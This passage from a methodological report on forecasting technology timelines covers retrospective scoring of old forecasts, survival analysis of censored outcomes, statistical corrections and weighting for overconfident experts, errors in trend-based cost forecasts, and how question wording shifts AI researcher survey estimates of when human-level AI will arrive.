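Fye and colleagues found that forecasts were as likely to overestimate the time to an event as to underestimate it. Quantitative methods, such as extending a trend, best predicted when an event would happen, while experts best predicted whether it would. The project later grew to 1,055 verified forecasts. According to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026), trend-based and short-range forecasts again did better than the rest,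 but the researchers could not build a model to predict which forecasts would be accurate.

Open Philanthropy then commissioned a study of forecasts made ten or more years ahead. Mullins (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, drew 761 checkable forecasts from 16 documents published between 1964 and 2000. The forecasts covered technology, population, the economy, energy and natural resources. Analysts established what had happened for 435 of them. Under the 30% rule, 35% of all the forecasts succeeded, as did 37% of the 128 about technology.

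The success rate hardly varied with the length of the forecast: it was 34% for ten years, 33% for 11 to 20 years and 36% for longer forecasts. The rule allows 3 years of error on a ten-year forecast and 9 on a thirty-year one, so a constant success rate suggests that errors grow roughly in proportion to the length of the forecast. This supports correcting durations by ratios. But Fye and colleagues found that the success rate fell steeply for longer forecasts, which implies that errors in the forecasts they studied grew more than proportionally.

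The success rates also allow a rough estimate of width. If forecasts are centred correctly and every event eventually happens, a 37% success rate under the 30% rule implies a log spread of about 0.64, and a 14% rate implies about 1.75. The expert in the running example has a log spread of 0.29, which would give a 71% success rate. These estimates are too wide if the forecasts were off-centre or some events will never happen, because both also lower the success rate.

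The table shows the methods with more than ten forecasts in Mullins's main analysis, which left out 12 forecasts that were off by more than 23 years.

| Method | Forecasts | Successes | Events that had happened | Average date error for those events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert opinion | 58 | 17% | 19 | 6.3 years earlier than forecast |
| Games and scenarios | 128 | 31% | 64 | 0.8 years earlier |
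| Models | 107 | 38% | 63 | 1.4 years earlier |
| Qualitative trends | 36 | 42% | 25 | 0.4 years earlier |
| Quantitative trends | 78 | 49% | 52 | 0.6 years later |

Experts had the lowest success rate and the smallest share of forecast events that had happened, so the earlier finding that experts are best at predicting whether an event will happen did not hold here. Nearly all of these expert forecasts came from a 1964 RAND Corporation study by Gordon and Helmer, so it is hard to generalise from them.

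Mullins concluded that every method beat a random guess, which would succeed 21% of the time. But the experts succeeded 17% of the time, and the test showed only that this was not significantly below 21%, which doesn't establish that they did better than guessing. An appendix that restores the outliers gives the experts 15%, which is significantly below 21% at the 5% level. The guess had an advantage, though, because Mullins calculated its success rate by assuming that every event happens within 59 years, and many of the real events had not happened at all. Muehlhauser did not find the comparison convincing either.

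Some of the early errors are also doubtful, because five of the 12 outliers concern events that had already happened when the forecaster wrote. One event that Gordon and Helmer expected by 1984 is dated to 1942. They either did not know about it or meant something more ambitious, as the analysts often suspected in such cases.

### Events that have not happened yet

Mullins concluded that long-range forecasts are equally likely to be too early or too late. But the date error can be measured only for events that have happened, and more than 40% of the forecast events had not. Leaving out these censored forecasts biases the average error.

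In a hypothetical example, experts give a median of 10 years for each of 100 technologies, and the actual times are lognormal with a median of 15 years and a log spread of 0.665. The right stretch factor is therefore 1.5. Someone who scores the forecasts after 10 years finds 27 technologies completed, all of them before their forecast dates, because any late ones would still be unfinished. The table shows what the scorer would find at different times.

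| Scored after | Technologies completed | Average error among the completed ones |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 27 | 3.0 years earlier than forecast |
| 20 years | 67 | 1.4 years later |
| 30 years | 85 | 4.2 years later |
| When all are complete | 100 | 8.7 years later |

After 10 years the record makes optimistic experts look pessimistic. An analyst who trusted it would move new forecasts earlier and make them worse.

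Something similar seems to have happened with the RAND experts. Nineteen of the 58 events they forecast had happened, on average 6.3 years before the forecast date, which taken alone suggests pessimism. The other 39 had not happened by 2018. No forecast in the data looked more than 36 years ahead, so the events forecast in 1964 were due by 2000 at the latest, and those 39 were at least 18 years overdue. If all 39 had happened as soon as Mullins finished, the 58 events would have been about 10 years late on average.

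The open forecasts also put a lower limit on the stretch factor. By 2018, 54 years had passed since the RAND study, at least 1.5 times the longest duration it forecast. Since about two-thirds of the events were still open, the median ratio of actual to forecast time must be at least 1.5. A few of the 39 may not be open, because under Mullins's rules analysts did not look for a later date when a forecast said that an existing condition would continue. Many others would have to be misclassified to bring the median down to 1. The estimate still comes from one panel in 1964, and from the forecasts that the analysts could verify.

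Survival analysis, which medical statisticians developed for patients who are still alive when a study ends, can use forecasts of technologies that have not yet arrived without guessing when they will. Its simplest version is the Kaplan–Meier method. Suppose an analyst has ten old forecasts. Four of the technologies arrived, at 0.5, 0.8, 1.2 and 2.0 times the forecast duration. The other six have not arrived after 0.6, 1.0, 1.0, 1.5, 1.5 and 2.5 times their forecast durations. At each multiple where a technology arrived, the analyst counts the technologies known not to have arrived earlier and calculates the share that did not arrive at that point either. Multiplying these shares up to a given multiple gives the estimated share of all technologies that have not arrived by then.

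| Arrival at this multiple of the forecast | Known to be waiting just before | Share that went on waiting | Estimated share of all still waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10 | 9/10 | 90% |
| 0.8 | 8 | 7/8 | 79% |
| 1.2 | 5 | 4/5 | 63% |
| 2.0 | 2 | 1/2 | 32% |

The technology that has so far reached 0.6 counts in the first row and then drops out, because nobody knows yet whether it will still be unfinished at 0.8. The estimated share still unfinished falls below half at 2.0, so the median stretch factor is 2.0. The four completed cases alone have a median of 1.0, which would have suggested no correction. The estimate of 2.0 is shaky because its last step depends on only two technologies.

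The method assumes that a technology still open at some multiple has the same prospects as the others that lasted that long. This assumption fails if, for example, scorers stop tracking forecasts that look hopeless, because those forecasts then drop out of the counts.

An analyst who assumes a shape for the distribution can estimate the late cases even from a short record. The analyst finds the median and log spread that make the whole record most probable. Each completed case contributes the probability density at its actual time, and each open case contributes the probability of waiting longer than it has waited so far. A rough version can be done by hand for the 100 technologies, of which about 13 were complete after 7 years and 27 after 10. On a normal curve, those shares lie 1.13 and 0.61 standard deviations below the middle. The gap of about 0.51 standard deviations corresponds to ln(10/7),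 or 0.357, which gives a log spread of about 0.69 and a median of about 15.3 years. Both are close to the true values, even though none of the late cases has been completed yet.

That accuracy depends on the lognormal shape being right, since the later part of the curve is extrapolated. The early record also can't be used to tell a slow technology from one that will never arrive, just as early follow-up can't be used to tell cured patients from those who will relapse late.

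### Late fusion, early vaccines

Fusion power is the best-known late technology. In 1955 the Indian physicist Homi Bhabha predicted that scientists would learn to control the release of fusion energy within two decades. In December 2022 an American laboratory got more energy out of a fusion reaction than its lasers had delivered to the fuel. If that counts as completion, the stretch factor for Bhabha's forecast is about 3.4. If completion means selling electricity, the forecast is still open after 71 years, the factor is already above 3.5, and an average over completed cases would leave the forecast out. This is a single forecast, and people remember it because it was so wrong.

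Forecasts of energy costs have mostly been too pessimistic. They give a cost for a fixed year, but a cost that falls faster than expected also reaches any given level sooner. Meng and colleagues found that forecasts had underestimated progress in almost all the technologies they studied. They also compared experts with simple statistical models that extend past cost trends. The models' ranges contained the actual costs much more often than the experts' ranges did, and the models' medians were closer to those costs. The models were also too pessimistic, so expert psychology can't be the only cause.

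Wind power is a rare case where we can see a field's experts revise their forecasts. *Expert elicitation survey predicts 37% to 49% declines in wind energy costs by 2050* (Wiser, Rand and colleagues, 2021) reports a 2020 survey of wind experts, conducted five years after an earlier one. By then, costs had fallen far more than experts had predicted in 2015. In the 2020 survey, experts expected costs in 2050 to be about half of what they had forecast in the earlier survey.

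Vaccine experts were also too pessimistic in 2020. That June, Kane, Kimmelman and colleagues asked 28 of them when a vaccine would be available to the general public in the United States or Canada (*Expert Forecasts of COVID-19 Vaccine Development Timelines*, 2020). Typically, they gave September or October 2021 as their best guess, June 2021 as the soonest date and July 2022 as the latest. Every American adult was eligible by 19 April 2021, before the typical soonest date. The wait was about 10 months, against a forecast of about 15.

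Adjusting the experts' forecasts to match past vaccines would have made them less accurate. The fastest earlier vaccine, against mumps, had taken about four years, so the adjustment would have moved the experts' dates later. Governments had never spent so much to speed up a vaccine or paid for manufacturing before the trial results were in. The 28 answers cover only one outcome, though, because every expert was forecasting the same event.

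### Confident pessimism

The vaccine experts gave a range, but scientists sometimes say only that a technology is more than fifty years away, often just after agreeing that the future is very hard to predict. Muehlhauser argues that these statements contradict each other. Someone who can't see how to solve a problem lacks information about its difficulty, and may mistake this for evidence that it is extremely difficult. Ignorance should widen the range in both directions, but a confident lower limit rules out all the early dates. Wilbur Wright recalled telling his brother in 1901 that people would not fly for fifty years, and the two of them flew two years later.

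Under the lognormal model, such a limit implies a much later median. If a scientist is 90% sure that a technology is more than fifty years away, her median is 180 years with a log spread of 1, which is modest for someone who professes ignorance, and about 340 years with a log spread of 1.5. She would need positive reasons to think the problem is that hard.

She might instead think that the technology will probably never arrive, which can be reasonable even without special knowledge of it. More than half of the innovations on Kahn and Wiener's list had not arrived after 33 years, and that record supports giving a low probability to an arbitrary item on such a list. Muehlhauser's argument applies to people whose only reason for the lower limit is that they can't see how the thing could be done. Stories like Wright's show that such limits can be badly wrong, but not how often, because people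 collect the failures and forget the many confident denials that were right.

### Whether to move the date at all

The direction of the correction seems to depend on the field. Forecasts for energy costs and the COVID-19 vaccine needed earlier dates, while those for fusion and the RAND forecasts needed later ones. A general stretch factor taken from any one of these cases would make forecasts in some other field worse.

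It is harder to tell in advance which kind of field a new technology belongs to. About 80% of Kahn and Wiener's forecasts on computers and communication came true, against less than half in every other field. Albright attributes this to steady trends in capability and cost that were already visible in 1967. Kott and Perconti found a similar divide: forecasts averaged a score of 0.87 for technologies that gather or process information and 0.65 for those with mainly physical effects, such as guns, armour and vehicles. A steady trend appears to make arrival by a deadline more likely. But neither study measured how early the successes came, so they don't show whether forecasts in trend-driven fields should be moved earlier or are already about right. Experts on wind power were too pessimistic even though it also had a long cost trend.

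Overconfidence looks like a more general fault than optimism, because confident forecasts failed in both directions. Kahn and Wiener were too sure that innovations would arrive, and the vaccine experts were too sure that a vaccine would not arrive before June 2021. However, the evidence from technology forecasts is weaker than the evidence from quizzes. Few of the old forecasts included ranges, and outcomes outside those ranges mostly fell on one side, which could also happen if the ranges were centred too early or too late.

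An analyst with no scored forecasts from a similar field has little reason to choose a stretch factor other than 1, but good reason to be unsure of it. In the lognormal model, this means setting b to 1 and t to a substantial value. The success rate for Mullins's technology forecasts implies a total log spread of about 0.64. Widening the log spread of the expert in the running example from 0.29 to 0.64 requires a t of about 0.57, close to the 0.6 used earlier.

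## Statistical corrections learned from past errors

If an analyst has an expert's past ranges and their outcomes, the simplest correction uses only the share of ranges that contained the outcome. As with the quiz ranges, if 90% ranges contained only half of all outcomes, they should be widened by a multiplier of 1.645/0.674, or 2.44, assuming they are centred correctly and the errors are normal. Applying this multiplier on the logarithmic scale changes the factor of 1.6 for the expert in the running example to 1.6^2.44, or 3.15, so her range becomes 2.5 to 25 years.

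The multiplier depends on both the experts' intended confidence level and the coverage. Falconer and colleagues cite studies in which as few as 65% of the experts' 95% ranges contained the true value. At 65% coverage, the ranges would need to be 1.96/0.935, or 2.1, times as wide.

### What ten old forecasts can tell

If the 50% figure comes from ten forecasts, five of which had ranges that contained the outcome, a 95% confidence interval for the true coverage runs from 19% to 81%, and the multiplier could be anything from 1.2 to 7. A multiplier of 1.2 hardly changes the expert's range, making it 4.5 to 14.4 years, while a multiplier of 7 widens it to between about four months and 210 years. A hundred forecasts with the same coverage would narrow the multiplier to between 1.9 and 3.2.

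Coverage doesn't measure the size of a miss, so a miss by a month counts the same as a miss by a decade. The analyst can instead divide each past error by the log spread the expert had stated, then take the root mean square. If ten forecasts give 2.44, the 95% interval for that estimate is 1.7 to 4.3. To allow for this uncertainty in her next range, the analyst replaces 1.645 with 1.81, the corresponding value from a Student's t distribution with ten degrees of freedom. This widens the range by another 10%, to between 2.3 and 28 years.

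Both calculations assume that errors are normally distributed. If the errors instead followed a t distribution with three degrees of freedom, which has heavier tails, ranges with 50% coverage would need a multiplier of 3.1 to reach 90%, and the expert's range would become 1.9 to 34 years. Ten outcomes are too few to distinguish the two distributions.

### Correcting the centre and each side separately

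Clemen and Lichtendahl (2002), in *Debiasing Expert Overconfidence*, built a model that estimates the errors in both the centre and the width of an expert's ranges, and lets the two sides of a range be wrong by different amounts. The analyst starts with the expert's 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles for past questions, together with the true values, and uses them to estimate three multipliers. The first multiplies her median. The other two multiply the distances from her stated median to her 5% and 95% quantiles. The model then places the corrected 5% and 95% quantiles at these enlarged distances from the corrected median.

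Suppose the multipliers for the expert in the running example were 1.5 for the median, 2 for the lower distance and 3 for the upper distance. Her median would grow from 8 years to 12. Her lower distance would grow from 3 years to 6, putting the corrected 5% quantile at 6 years, and her upper distance would grow from 4.8 years to 14.4, putting the corrected 95% quantile at 26.4 years.

The model calculates how plausible each possible set of multipliers is. Each set turns the expert's old answers into corrected distributions, with 45% of the probability spread evenly between the median and each outer quantile, and 5% in a tail beyond each outer quantile. A set is more plausible if these distributions gave high probability to the true values. The result is a distribution for each multiplier instead of a single best value, and the analyst averages over these distributions when correcting a new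 forecast.

Clemen and Lichtendahl tried this on a study of the danger that space debris poses to manned spacecraft. Seven experts had estimated how many radar-tracked objects entered orbit in each of 26 years. Expert 3's ranges missed the true value in 18 of those years, 12 times by being too high and 6 by being too low, while a calibrated expert would have missed two or three times. The typical estimates of Expert 3's multipliers were 0.41 for the median, 2.07 for the distance from the median to the bottom of the range, and 7.73 for the distance to the top. For the following year, the model changed Expert 3's median from 712 to 335 and the range from 572 to 865 into one from 2 to 1,490.

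The lower end is so close to zero because subtracting an enlarged distance can give a negative number, which is impossible for a count of objects, so the model puts the excess probability at zero. Completion times can't be negative either. An analyst can avoid the problem by working with logarithms, where the first multiplier becomes a stretch factor and the other two become exponents on the ratios between the expert's quantiles. With a stretch factor of 1 and an exponent of 2.44 on both sides, this reduces to the coverage multiplier.

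Expert 3 had a record of 26 answers, but most experts have far fewer. Clemen and Lichtendahl therefore made a second version in which the seven experts' multipliers come from a common population. This version estimates the population from all seven records and uses it to help estimate each expert's multipliers. An expert with no record gets the population's typical values, which were 0.79 for the median, 1.83 for the lower distance and 5.07 for the upper.

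Suppose the right widening factor is typically 2, with a log spread of 0.4 across experts, and one expert's own record suggests a factor of 3. A simplified calculation that combines her record with the other experts' records gives a best estimate for her of about 2.7 if her record contains ten forecasts. If it contains only three, the estimate is about 2.4, because three forecasts give little evidence of how she differs from the others.

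Most of the widening can come from uncertainty about the correction. Clemen and Lichtendahl imagine a new space-debris expert who gives a median of 450 and a range of 400 to 500. Applying only the population's typical multipliers would give a range of 264 to 609. Their model averages over all the plausible multipliers and gives a range of 38 to 1,202. Adding the uncertainty t of a stretch factor to an expert's log spread has the same effect.

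Clemen and Lichtendahl did not compare the corrected ranges with later outcomes, so their demonstration does not show that those ranges are good. The 26 questions were also all about the same quantity in successive years, so an expert who misjudged its general level would miss many times for a single reason. Clemen and Lichtendahl still prefer correcting answers afterwards to relying on better elicitation alone. In five studies, training against overly narrow ranges improved the ranges but never completely removed the fault.

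### Weighting experts by test questions

Roger Cooke's classical model uses past errors to decide how much weight each expert's distribution gets when the analyst averages them, but leaves the distributions themselves unchanged. Hanea and Nane, in *An in-depth perspective on the Classical Model*, call it the best-known method of this kind, and a fairly demanding one.

The experts answer test questions from their own field as well as the questions the analyst needs answered. They don't know the answers to the test questions, but the analyst already does or soon will. In one study of food-borne illness, for example, experts were asked how many of 11,277 samples of ground beef had tested positive for salmonella in 2016 (the answer was 200).

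An expert's 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles divide the possible answers to each question into four intervals. If she is calibrated, the true values should fall into these intervals 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time. The following invented expert has answered 20 questions.

| True value fell | Expected | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| Below her 5% quantile | 1 | 6 |
| Between 5% and 50% | 9 | 5 |
| Between 50% and 95% | 9 | 4 |
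| Above her 95% quantile | 1 | 5 |

Her calibration score is the probability that a calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance. For each row, the analyst multiplies the observed count by the logarithm of observed over expected, then adds up the rows and doubles the total. That gives 2 × (6 ln 6 + 5 ln(5/9) + 4 ln(4/9) + 5 ln 5), or 25.2. Her score is the probability that a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom exceeds 25.2, which is about 0.000014. The approximation is rough when expected counts are as low as 1, but her ranges are clearly too narrow. An expert with counts of 2, 8, 8 and 2 would score about 0.62.

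This score measures the strength of the evidence against an expert, not how much her ranges need widening. With the same proportions over ten questions, her ranges would be just as bad, but the score would be about 0.006, or 400 times as high. Analysts can therefore compare scores only between experts who answered the same number of questions, and can't turn a score into a multiplier for widening ranges.

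The information score measures how concentrated an expert's distribution is compared with a background distribution that the analyst chooses, so a narrower distribution scores higher. If the background spreads probability evenly over the logarithm of time between 1 and 100 years, the expert's range of 5 to 12.8 years in the running example scores 1.13, and widening it to 2.5 to 25 years lowers the score to 0.37.

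An expert's weight is proportional to the product of her calibration and information scores, but she gets no weight if her calibration score is below a cutoff. In the usual version, the cutoff is the one that gives the combined forecast the best score. Calibration affects the weights much more than information does, because information scores might differ by a factor of three, while the two invented experts' calibration scores differ by a factor of 45,000.

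*Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) examined 33 professional studies and found that the best expert's calibration score was typically 890,000 times the worst expert's. *Expert elicitation* (Colson and Cooke, 2018) reports that fewer than a third of the individual experts were statistically accurate. The classical model therefore often relies on only one or a few experts in practice.

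### The dispute over equal weights

Performance weights are worth using only if they beat a simple average of the experts' distributions on new questions. They beat it in all but one of the 33 studies on the questions used to set the weights, but this is expected because the weights were chosen to fit those answers. A proper test would use the questions that each study was about, but their answers rarely become known. Researchers have therefore split the test questions, using some to set the weights and the rest to check them.

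Clemen raised the objection first. He removed one question at a time, recalculated the weights and predicted the removed question. Performance weights did better in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be due to chance. Lin and Cheng extended the analysis to 28 studies and then 40, and found that the advantage shrank on questions that had not been used to set the weights. This test also has a flaw, because removing a question that an expert got badly wrong raises her calibration score, so she has the most influence on the prediction for that question.

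Colson and Cooke instead used 80% of the questions to set the weights, and averaged the results over every possible choice of those questions. With ten questions, for example, there are 45 ways to choose eight. Performance weights had the better combined score in 26 of 33 studies. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) extended this to 49 studies, and performance weights won in 42. If the methods were equally good, the chance of so many wins would be about 2 in 10 million.

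However, the performance-weighted forecasts scored higher because they were narrower, not because they were better calibrated. The average calibration score on held-out questions was 0.43 with performance weights and 0.54 with equal weights, where perfect calibration would average 0.5. Performance weighting roughly doubled the information score, which corresponds to a 90% range half as long. With a calibration score a fifth lower and an information score twice as high, the product of the two is about 60% higher.

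Whether this is an improvement depends on what the forecast is for. A regulator who mainly wants to avoid surprises might prefer the wider, equally weighted forecast. The held-out sets are also too small to penalize narrow ranges much. With two questions, the best possible calibration score is only 31 times the worst, so the information score affects the result far more than it does when the analyst sets the weights. Cooke invented the method and co-wrote both of the large comparisons, so a test by researchers with no stake in it would be more convincing.

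The weights do seem to move the centre of the forecast closer to the true value. Colson and Cooke cite an analysis by Eggstaff and colleagues of an older set of studies, in which the true value was closer to the performance-weighted median in 74% of 75 million held-out predictions. These predictions come from repeatedly splitting the same few hundred questions, so they are much weaker evidence than 75 million independent predictions would be. Cooke and colleagues compared medians across 570 predictions, apparently using the same questions to set the weights. Errors were about 13% larger with equal weighting than with performance weighting, and larger still with a plain average of the experts' medians.

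### Widths from the errors of trend forecasts

When a technology's cost has been falling steadily, an analyst can measure how wrong simple trend forecasts have been instead of relying on an expert's range. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, did this for 53 technologies, including transistors, solar panels, chemicals and beer. For every possible starting year in the past, they extended the trend of the previous five yearly changes and compared the forecast with what happened. This produced 6,391 forecasts for up to 20 years ahead.

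In their model, the logarithm of the cost changes each year by a fixed trend plus a random shock, and the shocks accumulate. The forecaster estimates the trend as the average of the last m yearly changes and extends it h years ahead. If K is the standard deviation of the shocks, two things make the forecast wrong:

- The h future shocks are unpredictable, which adds a variance of K²h.
- The average of m past changes has a variance of K²/m, and extending it over h years multiplies its error by h, which adds K²h²/m.

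The error variance is therefore K²(h + h²/m). The two terms in the bracket are equal when the forecast horizon is as long as the past record. With five past changes (m = 5) and a forecast 20 years ahead (h = 20), the bracket is 20 + 80, so four-fifths of the variance comes from not knowing the trend. With 33 past changes, it is about 20 + 12. The forecaster also has to estimate K, which changes the error distribution from a normal to a Student's t with m − 1 degrees of freedom.

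Once the errors are divided by K, the same formula applies to every technology. Farmer and Lafond could therefore pool all 53 technologies and test the formula against thousands of errors, although most of the individual records covered only 10 to 40 years. The errors grew with h as predicted, but the squared errors were about twice the predicted size. Farmer and Lafond explained this by assuming that part of each year's shock carries over into the next, and a single carry-over value, 0.63, fitted forecasts for all 20 horizons.

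Farmer and Lafond chose that value partly to match the real forecast errors, while a direct estimate from the cost records gave about 0.25. The higher value may be compensating for something the model leaves out. For an analyst who wants a realistic width, matching the real errors matters more than matching the direct estimate. Farmer and Lafond also note that ranges based on how well a model fits its own data tend to be too narrow, which is a reason to measure errors on forecasts of years not used to fit the model.

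More elaborate trends may not change forecasts much. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, 2017) explains why forecasts that tie cost to cumulative production often give similar results to those that assume costs fall exponentially over time.

Even a tested method can give very wide ranges for a technology with decades of data. In *Universality and predictability of technology diffusion* (Wagenvoort, Lafond and colleagues, 2026), the median forecast for the world's solar electricity in 2050 is about 85 petawatt-hours a year, with a 90% range from 18 to 290, or a log spread of about 0.85.

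### From an error in cost to an error in the date

Suppose a technology counts as complete when its cost falls to a certain level. If the cost turns out higher than forecast, the technology is completed late, and the delay is roughly the error in log cost divided by the yearly fall in log cost. An error of 0.5 means a delay of one year if log cost falls by 0.5 a year, but five years if it falls by 0.1 a year.

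The table applies Farmer and Lafond's formula to a target that the trend would reach in 10 years, using the carry-over of 0.63 and their estimates for four technologies. It treats K as known.

| Technology | Yearly fall in log cost | K | Error in log cost after 10 years | Error in the date | 90% range for the date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors | 0.50 | 0.24 | 1.15 | 2.3 years | 7 to 15 years |
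| DNA sequencing | 0.84 | 0.83 | 4.7 | 5.6 years | 4.6 to 37 years |
| Solar modules | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.73 | 7.3 years | 3.6 to 44 years |
| Primary aluminium | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.38 | 19 years | 1.4 years to no upper limit |

The errors are standard deviations. The cost of transistors was harder to predict than the cost of solar modules, but the date when transistors would reach a given cost was much easier to predict because their cost fell so fast. The cost of DNA sequencing fell even faster, but erratically, and the record contained only 12 yearly changes.

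Dividing by the speed of the trend works only for small errors. For solar modules, it would give a symmetrical 90% range from 2 years before the forecast date to 22 years after it. To avoid this, the last column uses the times when the chance that the cost is below the target reaches 5% and 95%. These ranges extend further on the late side, because a trend that is slower than it looked takes disproportionately longer to reach the target. Their lower ends are slightly late, because a fluctuating cost can reach the target and then rise again.

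For aluminium, the chance levels off at about 87% and never reaches 95%, because the record leaves a 13% chance that the true trend is flat or rising. An analyst can therefore use the trend itself to estimate the probability of "never", which is small for technologies with long, steep records.

The transistor range has a log spread of about 0.23, narrower than the running expert's 0.29. Her range could therefore be reasonable if her technology depended only on a trend as fast and steady as that one, but few technologies do. Speed alone makes dates only a little more predictable, because faster trends were also noisier across the 53 technologies, with K rising by about 0.76 for every 1 added to the yearly fall. With 30 past changes and a ten-year target, a technology that fits this pattern has a date error of about 3.9 years if its cost halves every year, compared with 4.7 years if its cost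 takes seven years to halve.

All this requires the expert to know which cost or performance level will make the technology complete. Uncertainty about that level adds to the error in the date. For solar modules, being wrong about the target by a factor of two would move the date by almost seven years in either direction.

### Whether past errors resemble future ones

Every correction so far treats the new forecast as exchangeable with the old ones. This means that, before seeing the outcomes, an analyst would have no reason to expect different errors from one forecast than from another.

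The trend forecasts passed part of this test. Farmer and Lafond found that errors kept falling as they raised the number of past changes used from 4 to 16, at about the rate that a constant trend would produce. If underlying trends often changed, adding older data would eventually have made the forecasts worse. At horizons of more than 11 years, though, progress tended to be slower than forecast, and fewer technologies had records long enough to check this.

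The choice of technologies also helped the forecasts. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 that showed no statistically significant improvement over their full records, including nuclear electricity, whose cost rose. A forecaster at the time would not have known which ones to drop. The remaining errors come from technologies that turned out to improve, just as the ratios in a reference class come from finished projects, so ranges built from them understate the chance that a technology will be completed very late or never.

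A new technology may have no record from which to estimate a trend. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes a method that Sievert and colleagues (2024) developed for such cases. They asked experts to rate how complex a technology's design is and how much it has to be customised, then used the ratings to choose a range of learning rates from past technologies. For solar panels, onshore wind and concentrated solar power, 83% to 100% of the projected ranges overlapped with actual costs. The experts judge which past technologies the new one resembles, and the width of the forecast comes from those technologies. The method doesn't determine the form of the trend, which also affects the forecast. *The structure of technological learning* shows that, for hydrogen electrolysers, different defensible learning models give materially different costs even with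 the same learning rate.

Cooke and colleagues found that some experts were better than others at stating their uncertainty, not just luckier. They tested this by randomly exchanging answers between the members of each panel. If only luck separated the experts, the differences between them would have been as large in the shuffled panels as in the real ones. They were smaller, and the probability of such a result by chance was below one in a million.

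Forecasts weighted by experts' test scores were better within one session, on questions that already had answers or soon would. An expert can know how well she estimates the number of contaminated beef samples without knowing how well she forecasts a discovery ten years away. Events that nobody on the panel has considered will probably cause a larger share of the error in a long forecast than in a short one, and weighting can't correct a mistake that all the experts share. To find out whether test scores predict skill at forecasting dates a decade away, researchers would need experts who answered test questions and made forecasts that came due at least ten years later. Neither of the large comparisons contains such cases.

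Analysts can make the test more like the real task by asking experts when milestones in the same field, expected within one to three years, will be completed. Scoring each answer as the ratio of actual to predicted time would show whether an expert's dates tend to be too early or too late, and whether her ranges are too narrow. It would not show whether the same errors apply to forecasts ten years out.

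The earlier calculation of shared records can include this doubt. It combined the typical widening factor of 2 with the factor of 3 suggested by the expert's ten test answers, and gave an estimate of 2.7. Suppose the typical factor comes from long-range forecasts, and the expert's own factor for such forecasts may differ from her factor on test questions by a log spread of 0.5, a figure nobody has measured. The estimate then falls to 2.3 and depends mostly on other people's long-range forecasts rather than her own test.

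Experts may also change their answers if they know an analyst will adjust those answers, as planners can when they expect an uplift. Clemen and Lichtendahl quote the statistician Leonard Savage, who warned that an analyst and an expert who suspects him of tempering her judgements "may well be on the escalator to perdition". Clemen and Lichtendahl concede that they have no strong counterargument, but think most experts would like to be calibrated. Cooke's method is less vulnerable to this problem because its scoring is designed to give an expert the most weight in the long run if she states what she really believes.

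## Surveys of AI researchers: how wording and pooling shape the distribution

Human-level AI has not arrived, so there is no record of past errors to use in correcting forecasts of it. Most of those forecasts come from surveys in which hundreds or thousands of researchers each answer a few questions, and an analyst combines the answers into one distribution of completion dates. The wording of the questions and the method of combining the answers can each shift the result by decades.

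### Four rounds of one survey

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has run the Expert Survey on Progress in AI since 2016. The survey asks people who publish at leading AI venues when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) will arrive. HLMI means that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The table shows when the combined forecast reaches a 50% chance of HLMI.

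| Answered in | Respondents | 50% year for HLMI | Years away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 45 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2059 | 37 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 24 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 18 |

The 2059 estimate comes from AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022), though later publications give it as 2060. The forecast wait fell by 13 years between the 2022 and 2023 rounds, and had fallen another 6 years by the end of 2024.

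Some of the change could come from who was in the sample. According to MIT Technology Review's *Experts Predict When Artificial Intelligence Will Exceed Human Performance*, the first round went to 1,634 people who had presented papers at two conferences in 2015, and about a fifth of them replied. For the latest round, AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses for researchers who had published at six venues in 2023. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), from the Hungarian news site Portfolio, reports that AI Impacts received 2,052 replies and kept 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake. The survey team thinks researchers at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, because those companies now publish less at such venues. The answers were also well over a year old when AI Impacts published them in 2026.

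All four dates assume that scientific work continues without major disruption. An unconditional forecast would also have to include the chance that a war or a depression stops research, which would make the dates later.

### Asking for a date or for a probability

AI Impacts gives half of its respondents a fixed-probabilities question and the other half a fixed-years question. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) lists the unprocessed answers from the 2023 round. The table shows those about HLMI.

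| Question | 15th percentile | Median answer | 85th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10% chance | 2 | 5 | 20 |
| Years until a 50% chance | 7 | 20 | 50 |
| Years until a 90% chance | 15 | 50 | 100 |
| Chance within 10 years | 0% | 10% | 50% |
| Chance within 20 years | 4% | 30% | 75% |
| Chance within 40 years | 10% | 50% | 95% |

Researchers asked for the date at which the chance would reach 50% gave a median answer of 20 years away. Others from the same pool, asked instead for the probability by a given date, gave a median of only 30% for 20 years and 50% for 40 years, so the wording alone seems to have doubled the time until a 50% chance.

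The wording of the question also affects forecasts of narrower milestones. In Adamczewski's analysis of forecasts for the automation of retail sales jobs, researchers who were asked for the probability by 2043 gave a median answer of 50%. Among those who were asked for the year when the probability would reach 50%, about 85% named 2043 or earlier.

Nobody knows which wording gives the better forecast, because HLMI has not yet been achieved and neither set of answers can be compared with an outcome. Both wordings could plausibly bias the answers. People asked to name a date may start from the near future and adjust too little. A list of 10, 20 and 40 years may be taken as a hint about the sensible range, leading people to spread their probabilities across it, much as they are drawn towards the default that a set of bins suggests. A list of 5, 10 and 20 years might have produced earlier forecasts.

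In the quiz experiments by Ferretti, Montibeller and von Winterfeldt, stretching worked best when people gave probabilities for fixed values. That is a reason to prefer asking about fixed years to get the width of the distribution right, but it doesn't show whether the centre should be 20 or 40 years away. Researchers could compare the two wordings using short-range milestones that have since resolved, though the wording that works better for forecasts three years ahead may not work better at forty.

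AI Impacts gives the two halves equal weight when combining them. This is a reasonable compromise when there is no evidence favoring either wording, but neither wording produced the resulting date.

### Tasks and occupations

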